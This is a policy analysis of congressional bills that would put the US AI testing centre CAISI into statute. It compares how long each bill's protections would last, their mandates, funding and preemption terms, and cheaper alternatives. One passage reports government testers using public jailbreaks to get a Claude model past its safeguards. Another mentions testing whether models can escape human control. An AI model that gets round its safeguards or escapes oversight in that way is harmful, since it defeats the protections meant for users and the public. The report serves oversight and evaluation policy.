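The House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 25, according to Roll Call. The details below come from the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the bill's original text.

The Commerce Secretary "shall establish" a centre in NIST within 60 days of enactment. A law with the words "There is established" creates a body as soon as it takes effect, but under this one the Secretary must act first. If he missed the deadline, a court could order him to act, because the duty is a single step with a fixed date. Once the centre existed, closing it would contradict the rest of the section, which gives it continuing work and requires an annual report on it. The wording could therefore matter a good deal in the first two months, but probably very little after that.

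The new name would be the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the old initials. Once the name was in a statute, a president could use a different one on the website but could not change the legal name. The drafters seem to have been in a hurry, since the bill's entry for the table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", and the bill calls NIST's director the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and "Innovation" instead of "Technology".

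Placing the centre in NIST would stop a Secretary from moving it elsewhere, but the Secretary could still lend its staff to the White House. The bill says that the Secretary "may", but need not, study whether to transfer the centre to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency. The study would also recommend a level of funding and any new powers.

**The director.** The Secretary, acting through NIST's director, must appoint a head of the centre with suitable experience within three months of enactment. The bill provides no Senate confirmation, no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so the White House could remove another director after four days. The deadline would end the present vacancy, but it runs only from enactment, so if the new director later resigned, the administration could leave the post empty indefinitely.

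One clause seems meant to address the centre's weak position inside the government. Under it, the director "shall be included" in any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convenes, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The clause would have helped CAISI in June 2026 only if the decision on Anthropic had gone through such a process, and Transformer's account suggests that it mostly did not.

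The bill's best protection for the centre's mission is a requirement to "conduct evaluations and assessments" of covered AI systems from developers in the United States and in foreign adversary countries. Today an administration can quietly tell CAISI to evaluate only Chinese models, which would be illegal under the bill.

The bill sets no number, deadline or minimum depth for the testing, so one American model a year might satisfy the duty. It also lets the executive define "covered artificial intelligence system". NIST's director, acting through the centre's director, has 180 days to publish a definition and can update it later, coordinating with the White House science office, the intelligence director and the cybersecurity agency CISA. An administration that wanted less testing could, without defying Congress, narrow the definition until it covered few American models, although a court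 might reject one that excluded them all.

Companies could still refuse to let the centre see a model before release, though the centre could test the public version afterwards. The director must set up a process for voluntary agreements, under which the centre would run classified or unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under another clause, the section gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

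**Publication.** The director "may" publish any evaluation, "as the Director determines appropriate". A director who published nothing would comply with the bill, so it would not have prevented the reported June 2026 order to stop publishing reports on leading models. Anything the centre publishes must go through NIST's normal internal review, but only as far as the director finds "practicable and appropriate".

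Information that a company shares with the director is exempt from public records requests, and the centre may not release it without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections are presumably meant to encourage companies to be frank, and they might, but they would have complicated the events of June. Kessler had said that Commerce relies on CAISI to assess such risks. Under H.R. 9363, the department could not have based a licence requirement on documents that Anthropic had given the centre.

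The text leaves unclear whether the centre's own test results count as information "shared with or provided to the Director", since the company supplies the model but the centre produces the finding. If they do, the government could be barred from acting when its main testing body finds that an unreleased model is dangerous. If they don't, companies have less reason to volunteer their models. It would be better for Congress to settle this in the bill than to leave it to a court.

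The bill would let the Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary of roughly $290,000. That is well above the pay for the technical posts in CAISI's 2027 budget request. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the 15-person cap but withdrew it, saying the right number was not yet clear.

The cap is also badly worded, because it applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", and that subsection includes the Secretary's power to hire ordinary staff for the centre. Committee members discussed it as a cap on experts, which is the sensible reading. Read literally, however, it would allow the whole centre only 15 employees appointed under the bill, fewer than it has had in the past. Replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would remove the doubt.

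The bill authorises $20 million a year, a figure that a House procedural rule reportedly kept down. It also requires an annual report to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, due within 90 days of the president's budget. The report must cover the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages, and any new or expected AI capabilities that could affect national security. Members of Congress would therefore receive a report every year even if the public did not, and a missing report would be easy to notice.

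### Which changes of president each text would cover

H.R. 9363 would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031. It would therefore be in force for the inauguration on January 20, 2029 and nearly three years of the term that follows, but would lapse thirteen months before the inauguration on January 20, 2033.

The Great American AI Act draft would end its section on the centre after three years. On the same assumption, the section would expire in December 2029, eleven months into the next presidential term.

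| Provision, if enacted in December 2026 | Expires | In force on January 20, 2029? | In force on January 20, 2033? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre in the Great American AI Act draft | December 2029 | Yes | No |
| Centre in H.R. 9363 | December 2031 | Yes | No |
| Testbeds in S. 3952 | December 2033 | Yes | Yes |
| Centre in S. 3952 | No end date | Yes | Yes |
| Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act | No end date | Yes | Yes |

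Later enactment would change the results. Inaugurations come every four years, so a five-year law such as H.R. 9363 would always cover at least one. H.R. 9363 would cover those of both 2029 and 2033 if Congress enacted it after January 20, 2028. A three-year law can miss them. If Congress passed the draft's text in the spring of 2029, for example, it would expire in the spring of 2032, before the next inauguration.

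An end date also shifts the burden in Congress from the centre's opponents to its supporters. Opponents of a permanent centre have to pass a repeal, which supporters can block, but supporters of an expiring centre have to pass a renewal, which a single hostile committee chairman or a veto can stop. Under the draft, a president who took office in 2029 and disliked the centre's statute could let it expire by waiting until late December. The Commerce Department could still run the centre under its general powers, as it does now, but the centre would lose its statutory protection just when a new administration had settled in and chosen its priorities.

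H.R. 9363 also authorises funds for longer than its provisions would last. The authorisation runs through fiscal 2032, which ends on September 30 of that year, but the entire section containing it terminates five years after enactment. If the bill were enacted in December 2026, the authorisation would cover less than three months of fiscal 2032. The ban on using companies' information to regulate them is in the same section, so on its face it would expire too. A company deciding in 2031 whether to hand over sensitive material would have to consider that the ban might soon lapse.

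### S. 3952, a permanent centre with gentler work

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, would write CAISI into the law that governs NIST. NIST's director would have 90 days to establish the centre, and the bill sets no end date for the centre. Judged only on the legal basis it would give CAISI, the bill is stronger than the House's bills.

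Its weakness is the centre's mission, which is to "assist the private sector and agencies in developing voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The centre's seventeen functions include cataloguing existing tests, developing ways to label AI-generated content, helping agencies run their own evaluations, and listing occupations that need more AI training. They also include assessing AI systems using public or voluntarily provided information, but none requires the centre to evaluate the most advanced American models. Weapons appear mainly in a duty to "examine" safeguards against misuse. An administration could therefore keep the centre fully staffed and busy for years without learning whether a new model was dangerous.

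A separate part of the bill contains more of the security work. NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run testbeds, which must give priority to finding security vulnerabilities in AI systems, using classified facilities at the national laboratories where necessary. The subjects include autonomous hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Developers could volunteer their models for testing. This part does expire, seven years after enactment, and it doesn't assign the work to CAISI.

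S. 3952 would let NIST release company data only if it was aggregated and stripped of identifying details. Only the company and the centre could see confidential material, which is stricter than H.R. 9363 and might make it harder for CAISI to share what it learned with the National Security Agency. The bill would also require a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups. NIST's director would consult it at least quarterly, so its members would be among the first to notice if an administration neglected the centre.

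The bill would give the legal duties to NIST's director, whom the Senate confirms, rather than create a post of centre director. That avoids the problem of a vacant post, but leaves nobody whose main job is to run the centre.

### Whether the Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Early coverage focused on its limits on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also noted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described the draft as a way to codify existing programmes as well.

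The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would let the Commerce Secretary keep CAISI in NIST or move it directly under his own office. It provides that the Secretary "shall establish a center on artificial intelligence", without specifying where. H.R. 9363, from the same sponsor in the same month, includes the words "in the National Institute of Standards and Technology" at this point. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* also places the centre only "within the Department of Commerce". Several duties have the centre working with NIST's laboratories, which it could do from inside or outside NIST.

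There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice open. Besides measurement, this centre would license independent verification organisations, private auditors that check whether large AI developers follow their own safety plans and whether those plans are adequate. It could suspend or revoke an auditor's licence and refer violations to the Attorney General. NIST has built its reputation on voluntary standards, and companies that share data with it might be less open if other staff there were helping to prepare a lawsuit. The draft partly addresses this problem with a clause, like the one in H.R. 9363, that bars governments from using the information to regulate the company that provided it. It is not obvious how that clause would work in a centre that also receives audits in order to refer violations.

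The draft has the most generous funding terms of these texts. It authorises $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, available until spent. It also lets the director charge auditors and large developers fees to recover the centre's costs. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account that the director could use "without further appropriation", so an administration or an appropriations committee could not cut off the centre's funding simply by omitting a line from a spending bill. A separate source of money has similarly helped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stay open. But the fees are optional, because the draft provides only that the director "may" set them, and a director hostile to the centre could choose not to.

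All this would last three years, and Trahan's office says the limits on state laws would too. Those limits would cover state laws that specifically target AI model development, but not general laws, common-law claims or rules on how people use AI.

The text is still recognisably a draft. Its duties refer to "foreign competitors", for instance, but the term it defines is "foreign adversary".

### The FRONTIER Act's regulator

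In July Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as proposing audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models. The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), runs to 74 pages and never mentions CAISI. It makes a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the regulator, and creates the post in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, which is unusual for an under secretary but probably constitutional because the Secretary would supervise the work.

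Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules for licensing auditors and binding minimum requirements for large developers' plans to manage catastrophic risk. The Act counts a developer as large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

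The Act also contains the emergency power that was missing in June. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The process has these steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. In an emergency he can do this without warning the developer.
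2. He sends Congress a copy within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within thirty days of the request.
4. He can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and he can renew it only by making a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Nobody in the government, "including the President", could use any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have blocked the export-control letter to Anthropic if the letter rested on that kind of danger, but not if it rested on a lesser harm, such as a foreign intelligence service gaining a useful tool. A careful administration would therefore probably cite a lesser harm in its next letter.

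The Act authorises no appropriation. It requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers fees to cover "the expenses of administering this subsection", which deals only with the register of developers. Congress would have to appropriate money for writing rules, licensing auditors and reviewing incident reports. The Act also lacks the draft's special account, and agencies must normally pay the fees they collect into the Treasury's general fund. A president who disliked the regulator could appoint a caretaker as Under Secretary, request no budget and leave most of the rules unenforced.

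The FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its regulator or its limits on state law. States could no longer impose their own duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They would keep other powers, including those over consumer protection, children's safety and their own use of AI. If a later administration left the federal regulator unstaffed, states would still be unable to fill the gap. The draft's three-year limit reduces that danger, but its centre would expire at the same time.

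If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would be permanent, but the testing centre, CAISI, would still have no statute. Where the Secretary had published testing methods, he would need a technical assessment applying them before he could make a finding under them. CAISI is the obvious body to prepare that assessment, but the Act would not require him to keep it open.

### Broader designs

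The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a stronger testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part before releasing them, and provide code and model weights on request. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department's national laboratories already employ weapons scientists with the necessary clearances, staff NIST largely lacks. The bill, which has not become law, would create a power over releases that H.R. 9363 expressly withholds.

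Cantwell, who remains a sponsor of S. 3952, put forward a wider framework for AI in October 2026. Her support for both suggests that the Senate's centre was always meant to be only one part of federal AI policy.

The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill. A cabinet department would have a Senate-confirmed head, and no president could abolish it alone. But the Education Department had both protections in 2025 and still lost half its staff. The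 bill is also much further from becoming law than a proposal to give an existing centre a statute.

### AI bodies that Congress created through defence bills

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades, which makes it an attractive bill to attach other legislation to. Most federal AI bodies that have a statute got it through a defence bill. The January 2021 law that provided for the National AI Initiative Office, the National AI Advisory Committee and NIST's duties on AI was a division of that year's defence bill. H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act draft would both add the centre to that division.

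The National Security Agency created its AI Security Center under its own powers, and Congress later required it by statute, which is the path CAISI's supporters have in mind. The agency announced the centre in September 2023, about a month before the AI Safety Institute was announced. In December 2024 Congress passed a defence bill that required the agency's director to establish the centre but left out the institute. The difference probably had a lot to do with which committees were involved. The intelligence committees attach their own annual bill to the defence bill, so a provision they agree on has a reliable way to pass. The institute depended on the Science and Commerce committees, which had to ask for space in the defence bill. It also dealt with commercial AI companies, so more people had opinions about it.

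Congress created another body in the defence bill of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's job is to prepare for much more advanced AI, including systems that match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. The same section expires on December 31, 2027, more than a year before the next inauguration, so the committee's statute will not have to outlast a change of president.

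### The National AI Research Resource

The closest parallel to CAISI outside the defence bills is the National AI Research Resource, a computing programme for researchers that the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024. Like CAISI, it has outlasted Biden's order without a statute of its own.

The effort to put the resource into law is older than the effort for the testing centre. Members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023, and the House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, at the same meeting as the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. It also lapsed with that Congress. On June 25, 2026, the committee voted 29–0 for a new bill to establish the resource in law, Roll Call reported. According to the same report, Obernolte, the sponsor, argued that without shared computing, advanced research might happen "only behind closed doors" at large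 companies, and he made the same case for universities across the country. The draft Great American AI Act would also establish the resource and open it to small companies and government bodies as well as researchers.

The resource is politically easier to support than CAISI because it provides something universities in every state want and does not involve evaluating anyone's product. Even so, three years of bipartisan support have not produced a law, which suggests that the main obstacle for bills like these is getting floor time.

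### What happens when this Congress ends

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). H.R. 9363 had still not reached the floor in December. Obernolte had said in June that he expected to settle on the right amount of funding once the bill was ready for the floor.

This Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not become law expires then. H.R. 9363 won a unanimous committee vote, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number and the committee would have to approve it again. S. 3952, the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Sanders–Casar bill would also start over. The Great American AI Act draft has no formal status to lose. Reintroduction is quick because sponsors can copy the old text, but the new Congress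 will have new members and possibly new committee chairmen, who may want changes.

That leaves the defence bill for fiscal 2027 as the main way to pass anything in time. The House passed its version on July 22, and on December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two houses. Such a bill can carry a lot of unrelated legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including a State Department authorisation, a water resources act and a forestry act, and one section would codify the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. None of the division titles refers to AI, though a centre the size of CAISI would not need its own division. Both houses still had to pass the negotiated text and send it to the president.

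## The argument for authorisation, premise by premise

Unless Congress adds the centre to the defence bill before the end of December, its supporters will have to make their case again to a new Congress. The case has changed little since 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. It has five premises:

1. The government should keep testing advanced AI, whoever is president.
2. Without a statute, that testing is at real risk.
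3. A statute would reduce the risk.
4. The price of legislating now is acceptable.
5. No cheaper means would do as well.

The argument needs all five premises. For example, someone who thinks a line in the annual budget would protect the testing just as well can accept the other four and still see no need for a statute. Supporters usually argue at length for government testing but say much less about whether a law would protect it.

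Few people in Washington openly oppose giving the centre a statute, and the House Science Committee's vote for H.R. 9363 in June was unanimous. Critics mostly object to accompanying provisions. For example, in 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted that year's Senate bill to scale back diversity programmes.

A bigger obstacle is that congressional leaders have not made AI legislation a priority. AI executives met President Trump at the White House in September 2026, and Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). ABC News reported that Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

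### Why testing should continue under every president

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) makes the fullest case. Companies racing to release a model may skimp on protection against dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and customers can't easily tell when this happens. A public test lets customers compare models, which gives developers a financial reason to fix the problems. NIST has done this for facial recognition since 2017, testing algorithms that companies submit voluntarily and ranking them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds.

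The institute's early work suggests that an outside tester can find real problems. In November 2024 it reported that its researchers had used publicly available "jailbreaks" (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) to get an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give answers it should have refused to give.

Brookings' argument depends on the government publishing test results, though, because customers learn nothing from results it keeps to itself. CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing reports on leading American models. That leaves a narrower national security argument, that officials need to know what a model can do before criminals or hostile governments find out. The Trump administration seems to have accepted this argument, and it now wants these tests as its predecessor did, even though the two disagreed about most AI policy. When CAISI signed agreements with Google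 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called it a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation.

The main objection is democratic. Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI policy and won, so it would be hard to defend a government office that carried on with the old policy. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A Democrat could use the same argument in 2029 to drop the study of Communist Party talking points in Chinese models.

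But voters elect Congress too, and a law that both houses have passed has a stronger democratic claim than a Commerce Secretary's internal decision. Testing also leaves a president free to decide how to respond to the results. ABC News compares it to car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. A president who dislikes regulation can read that data and write no new rules. The democratic objection is much stronger against a statute that fixes every test in detail, because a new president may reasonably worry more about cyberattacks than about bias, or the reverse.

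Supporters of testing also disagree about which dangers matter. Brookings dismisses existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity, as "speculative and distracting". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the Senate in September that the most advanced systems pose "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Both camps want the government to test whether models can help with cyberattacks, but they would probably disagree about how much to spend on testing whether a model can escape human control. A statute vague enough to satisfy both would leave that decision to whoever runs the centre.

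### Whether the testing is at risk without a statute

In October 2024, over 60 companies, nonprofits and universities asked Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* quotes the two organisers. Brad Carson, the group's president, called authorisation the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year. Jason Oxman, who heads the trade association Information Technology Industry Council, said it would provide "certainty".

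The danger looked immediate in February 2025, when news outlets reported plans for deep staff cuts at NIST. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". The administration did not eliminate it, even though Congress did not act. By mid-2026 even Transformer, which supports a statute, wrote that CAISI "isn't under threat".

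The centre's survival is the best evidence against the premise. Trump revoked the policy behind the centre, but he has since asked Congress to more than double its budget. Still, this is one case, and the centre survived largely because Trump's officials found a use for it, which another president might not.

The more likely danger now is that another part of the government absorbs CAISI's work. In August 2026, according to CNN, some officials favoured routing model tests through the National Security Agency (NSA), and others suggested moving CAISI to a different department or into the White House. Two months later, Reuters relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials also thought the June executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The administration could do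 most of this without a new law.

Testing might well continue after such a move, because officials who face decisions about dangerous models will want somebody to test them. The NSA has a larger budget and knows more about cyberattacks, but its results would mostly be secret, and a White House office might not report freely either. The risk is therefore modest for government testing in general but much greater for independent, public testing. The administration has already cut back on publication.

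### Whether a statute would reduce that risk

Transformer argues that codifying CAISI would help protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Supporters also hope a statute would help CAISI recruit, since a scientist may hesitate to leave a secure job for an office that a Secretary can close. That is plausible, but CAISI has hired very good people without a statute. Low government pay and the removal of a director after four days have probably put off more candidates than the centre's legal status has.

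In a July 2024 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, 50 groups argued that a statutory basis would ensure that "companies of all sizes" continued to have a voice in the standards (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The largest developers can talk to CAISI directly through their testing agreements. Smaller companies depend more on open processes such as the consortium that the institute formed in February 2024, which began with more than 280 organisations. A statute would protect that access only if it required CAISI to consult smaller companies, as S. 3952 would.

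The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is an example of how little a statute can protect an agency. Congress established it by law in 2018. Like CAISI, it does technical security work and relies heavily on companies' voluntary cooperation. By June 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

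Supporters can point out that CISA still exists and that the next president will inherit a working agency. They can also point out that statutory agencies last longer on average, though this is partly because they have more political support. But CISA is big enough to lose a third of its staff and keep operating. CAISI has about 30 staff, and losing ten could end whole lines of research.

A statute protects best against formal closure, which now looks like the least likely of the dangers. To protect CAISI from what has happened to it since 2025, a law would have to cover publication, the removal of directors and the transfer of staff. H.R. 9363 covers none of these, although its duty to test American models would help. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do work similar to what it does now, "maybe a little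 bit better, and a little bit more".

A statute can also make a body less adaptable. Had Congress passed the Senate's 2024 bill, the AI Safety Institute's Biden-era name and mission would have been fixed in law when Trump took office. Lutnick could not have legally renamed it or rewritten its statutory duties, and an administration that disliked both might have left it without staff, though it's impossible to know. The freedom to rename it CAISI in 2025 may have helped to save it, although its supporters tend to treat the renaming as proof that it needed a statute.

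### The price of legislating now

Authorisation would cost little money. The larger drawbacks are what the law would fix in place and what Congress might trade away to pass it.

**Outdated definitions.** Defining an advanced model by its computing power is easy but risky, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of less computing. Biden's order set such a threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would keep the same number. Brookings gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model had cost $5.6 million. GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train, and V3 was comparable to a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o. A fixed threshold could soon exclude models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

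Broad wording stays current longer. For example, Congress's 2021 definition of artificial intelligence still covers the systems people use today. H.R. 9363 leaves the definition to NIST instead of fixing a threshold, but an administration could then narrow it. Congress could limit that risk by requiring the definition to cover a minimum set, for instance the most capable models from each of the largest developers, and letting NIST add others.

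**A weak mandate.** Many safety groups think voluntary testing isn't enough. The September 2026 letter to the Senate called for binding federal standards and mandatory, independent audits. On this view, Congress might pass a small bill for CAISI, claim to have dealt with AI safety and lose interest in anything stronger.

The groups that want stronger laws don't seem to fear this much. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the September letter, but Carson had also praised S. 3952 in Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements. The Alliance for Secure AI also supported both the letter and the bill, and its chief executive urged Congress to pass the Senate bill and then "follow it up" with more. They may be wrong about the politics, but NIST's 2021 mandate, which covered only voluntary work, did not stop members of Congress from proposing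 mandatory rules later.

The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, so it might prefer not to hear that a successful American product is dangerous. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's statement on their bill, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), does little to calm that worry. It advertises that the new version reflects Commerce's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre.

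The Atomic Energy Commission is a well-known precedent for the concern. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. The conflict is milder for CAISI, which doesn't regulate anyone, but it would get worse if Congress later gave the centre power over developers.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy, War or State departments, according to Transformer. All three have conflicts of their own. Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Pentagon buys a lot of AI and has fought Anthropic in court over how it may use the company's models. Commerce, despite its interest in growth, shut foreign users out of two of Anthropic's best models in June. Commerce is a reasonable home for a body that measures but a questionable one for a regulator, so the objection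 should worry supporters of the Great American AI Act draft more than supporters of H.R. 9363.

**Preemption of state law.** Neither H.R. 9363 nor S. 3952 would override any state law. Preemption becomes a problem when Congress combines the centre with other AI legislation, as the Great American AI Act draft would. That draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Transformer's view, the preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats and had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress.

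Senators tried a different bargain in September. Their draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

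People who care about AI safety disagree on whether such a trade would be worth it. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. The groups behind the September letter want federal rules to be a minimum that states can add to, and they warned senators not to swap strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

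Whether state laws are worth trading away depends on what the states would lose and what the federal government would do in return. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A voluntary testing centre can't replace such a law, however well Congress funds it, because it imposes no duties on developers. Anyone who wants more oversight would therefore lose by trading state laws for a centre alone, but might gain from binding federal rules if a later president enforced them, which Congress cannot guarantee.

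The politics may soon change, because Democrats take over the majority in January. After the election, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wanted the new Congress to set such standards. Democrats mostly disliked the preemption clause in the House draft, so supporters of a stand-alone centre may get better terms by waiting a few months. But the centre has no permanent director and could lose more people while they wait.

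### Cheaper ways to protect the work

Congress could protect the testing without naming CAISI. It could change NIST's AI mandate so that the agency "shall" test advanced models and publish its findings on a schedule. NIST could then reorganise its staff as it liked, as long as the testing continued. NIST's facial recognition tests are a precedent, since they have continued through two changes of president as an ordinary programme, without a centre named by Congress.

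However, facial recognition tests involve fewer secrets and matter much less to national security. A duty on NIST as a whole would also do nothing to keep CAISI's specialists together, and a team that took three years to build would be hard to replace. One bill can both name the centre and make testing mandatory. If Congress had to choose, mandatory testing by an unnamed office would still protect more of the work than a named centre with optional duties.

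Appropriations text is a quicker route than authorisation. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported that more than 80 organisations, companies and universities wrote to congressional appropriators in April 2024, asking them to fund NIST's AI budget request in full. A spending act that included "not less than $50 million for CAISI" would do more for the centre's staff and computers than an authorisation of the same size. Congress could also forbid NIST to spend the money on moving the centre. But that protection would normally last only a year, and the Education Department went ahead with staff transfers in 2026 despite restrictions in its spending law.

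A third option is to give the work to a body that Congress has already written into statute. Some officials wanted to route tests through the NSA, whose AI Security Center has this statutory basis. Others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Companies and foreign customers might also trust an intelligence agency less than a standards agency.

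*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a larger change to address a conflict of interest in which AI developers either test their own models or choose the firm that does. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and collect fees from developers that opted in. It would also assign auditors to developers, so that no auditor could win business by being lenient.

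The paper's proposal is partly a way to get round the Supreme Court. The paper cites *Slaughter*, the case on the president's power to remove agency officials, and *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Spreading the technical work among private auditors would put some of it outside a president's direct control.

The nearest model is the board that Congress set up in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, which is funded by fees from those companies. Its record on political independence is mixed. New leaders at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints the board, pushed out its chair in 2021 and again in 2025, each time after a change of president. A clearinghouse would therefore still be open to political pressure at the top. Joining would be voluntary, so a careless developer could stay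 out. Private auditors would also usually lack the classified knowledge that makes a government test of weapons risks useful, and the clearinghouse would need an Act of Congress to have much authority. It is a good addition to CAISI, but it would not be a cheaper substitute.

State bodies have the advantage that no president can close them, defund them or dismiss their directors. The Federation lists California, New York and Connecticut among the places whose recent laws have increased demand for AI audits. States can also require developers to disclose what they know, which CAISI cannot, and they can do this well. But they are poorly placed to run the national security tests, because a state agency would struggle to get classified intelligence about weapons or to make agreements with foreign governments. Congress could also override a state agency's powers.

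### Britain's larger institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a test of whether a body needs a statute to have good staff and enough money. Ministers set it up within the government's science department in the same month of 2023 as its American counterpart, now called CAISI, and did not need an Act of Parliament to do so. In 2025 it still had no statute, but it was already several times the size of CAISI.

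The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group, gave the highest estimate of the gap when it endorsed S. 3952 in February 2026.

| Source | British funding compared with CAISI's | British staff compared with CAISI's | CAISI figures in the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | About 8 times | Not given | $10 million a year |
| Transformer | Almost 6 times | More than 3 times | About $15 million this year |
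| CNN | "Much larger" | 3 times | Under $15 million a year, roughly 30 staff |
| Software & Information Industry Association | 10 times | 10 times | Not given |

The funding estimates are closer than they look. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and almost six times $15 million is just under $90 million. The multiples differ mainly because Transformer counts a temporary loan in CAISI's budget. The trade group's staff figure is harder to believe, because it would mean about 300 people if CAISI had 30 at the time.

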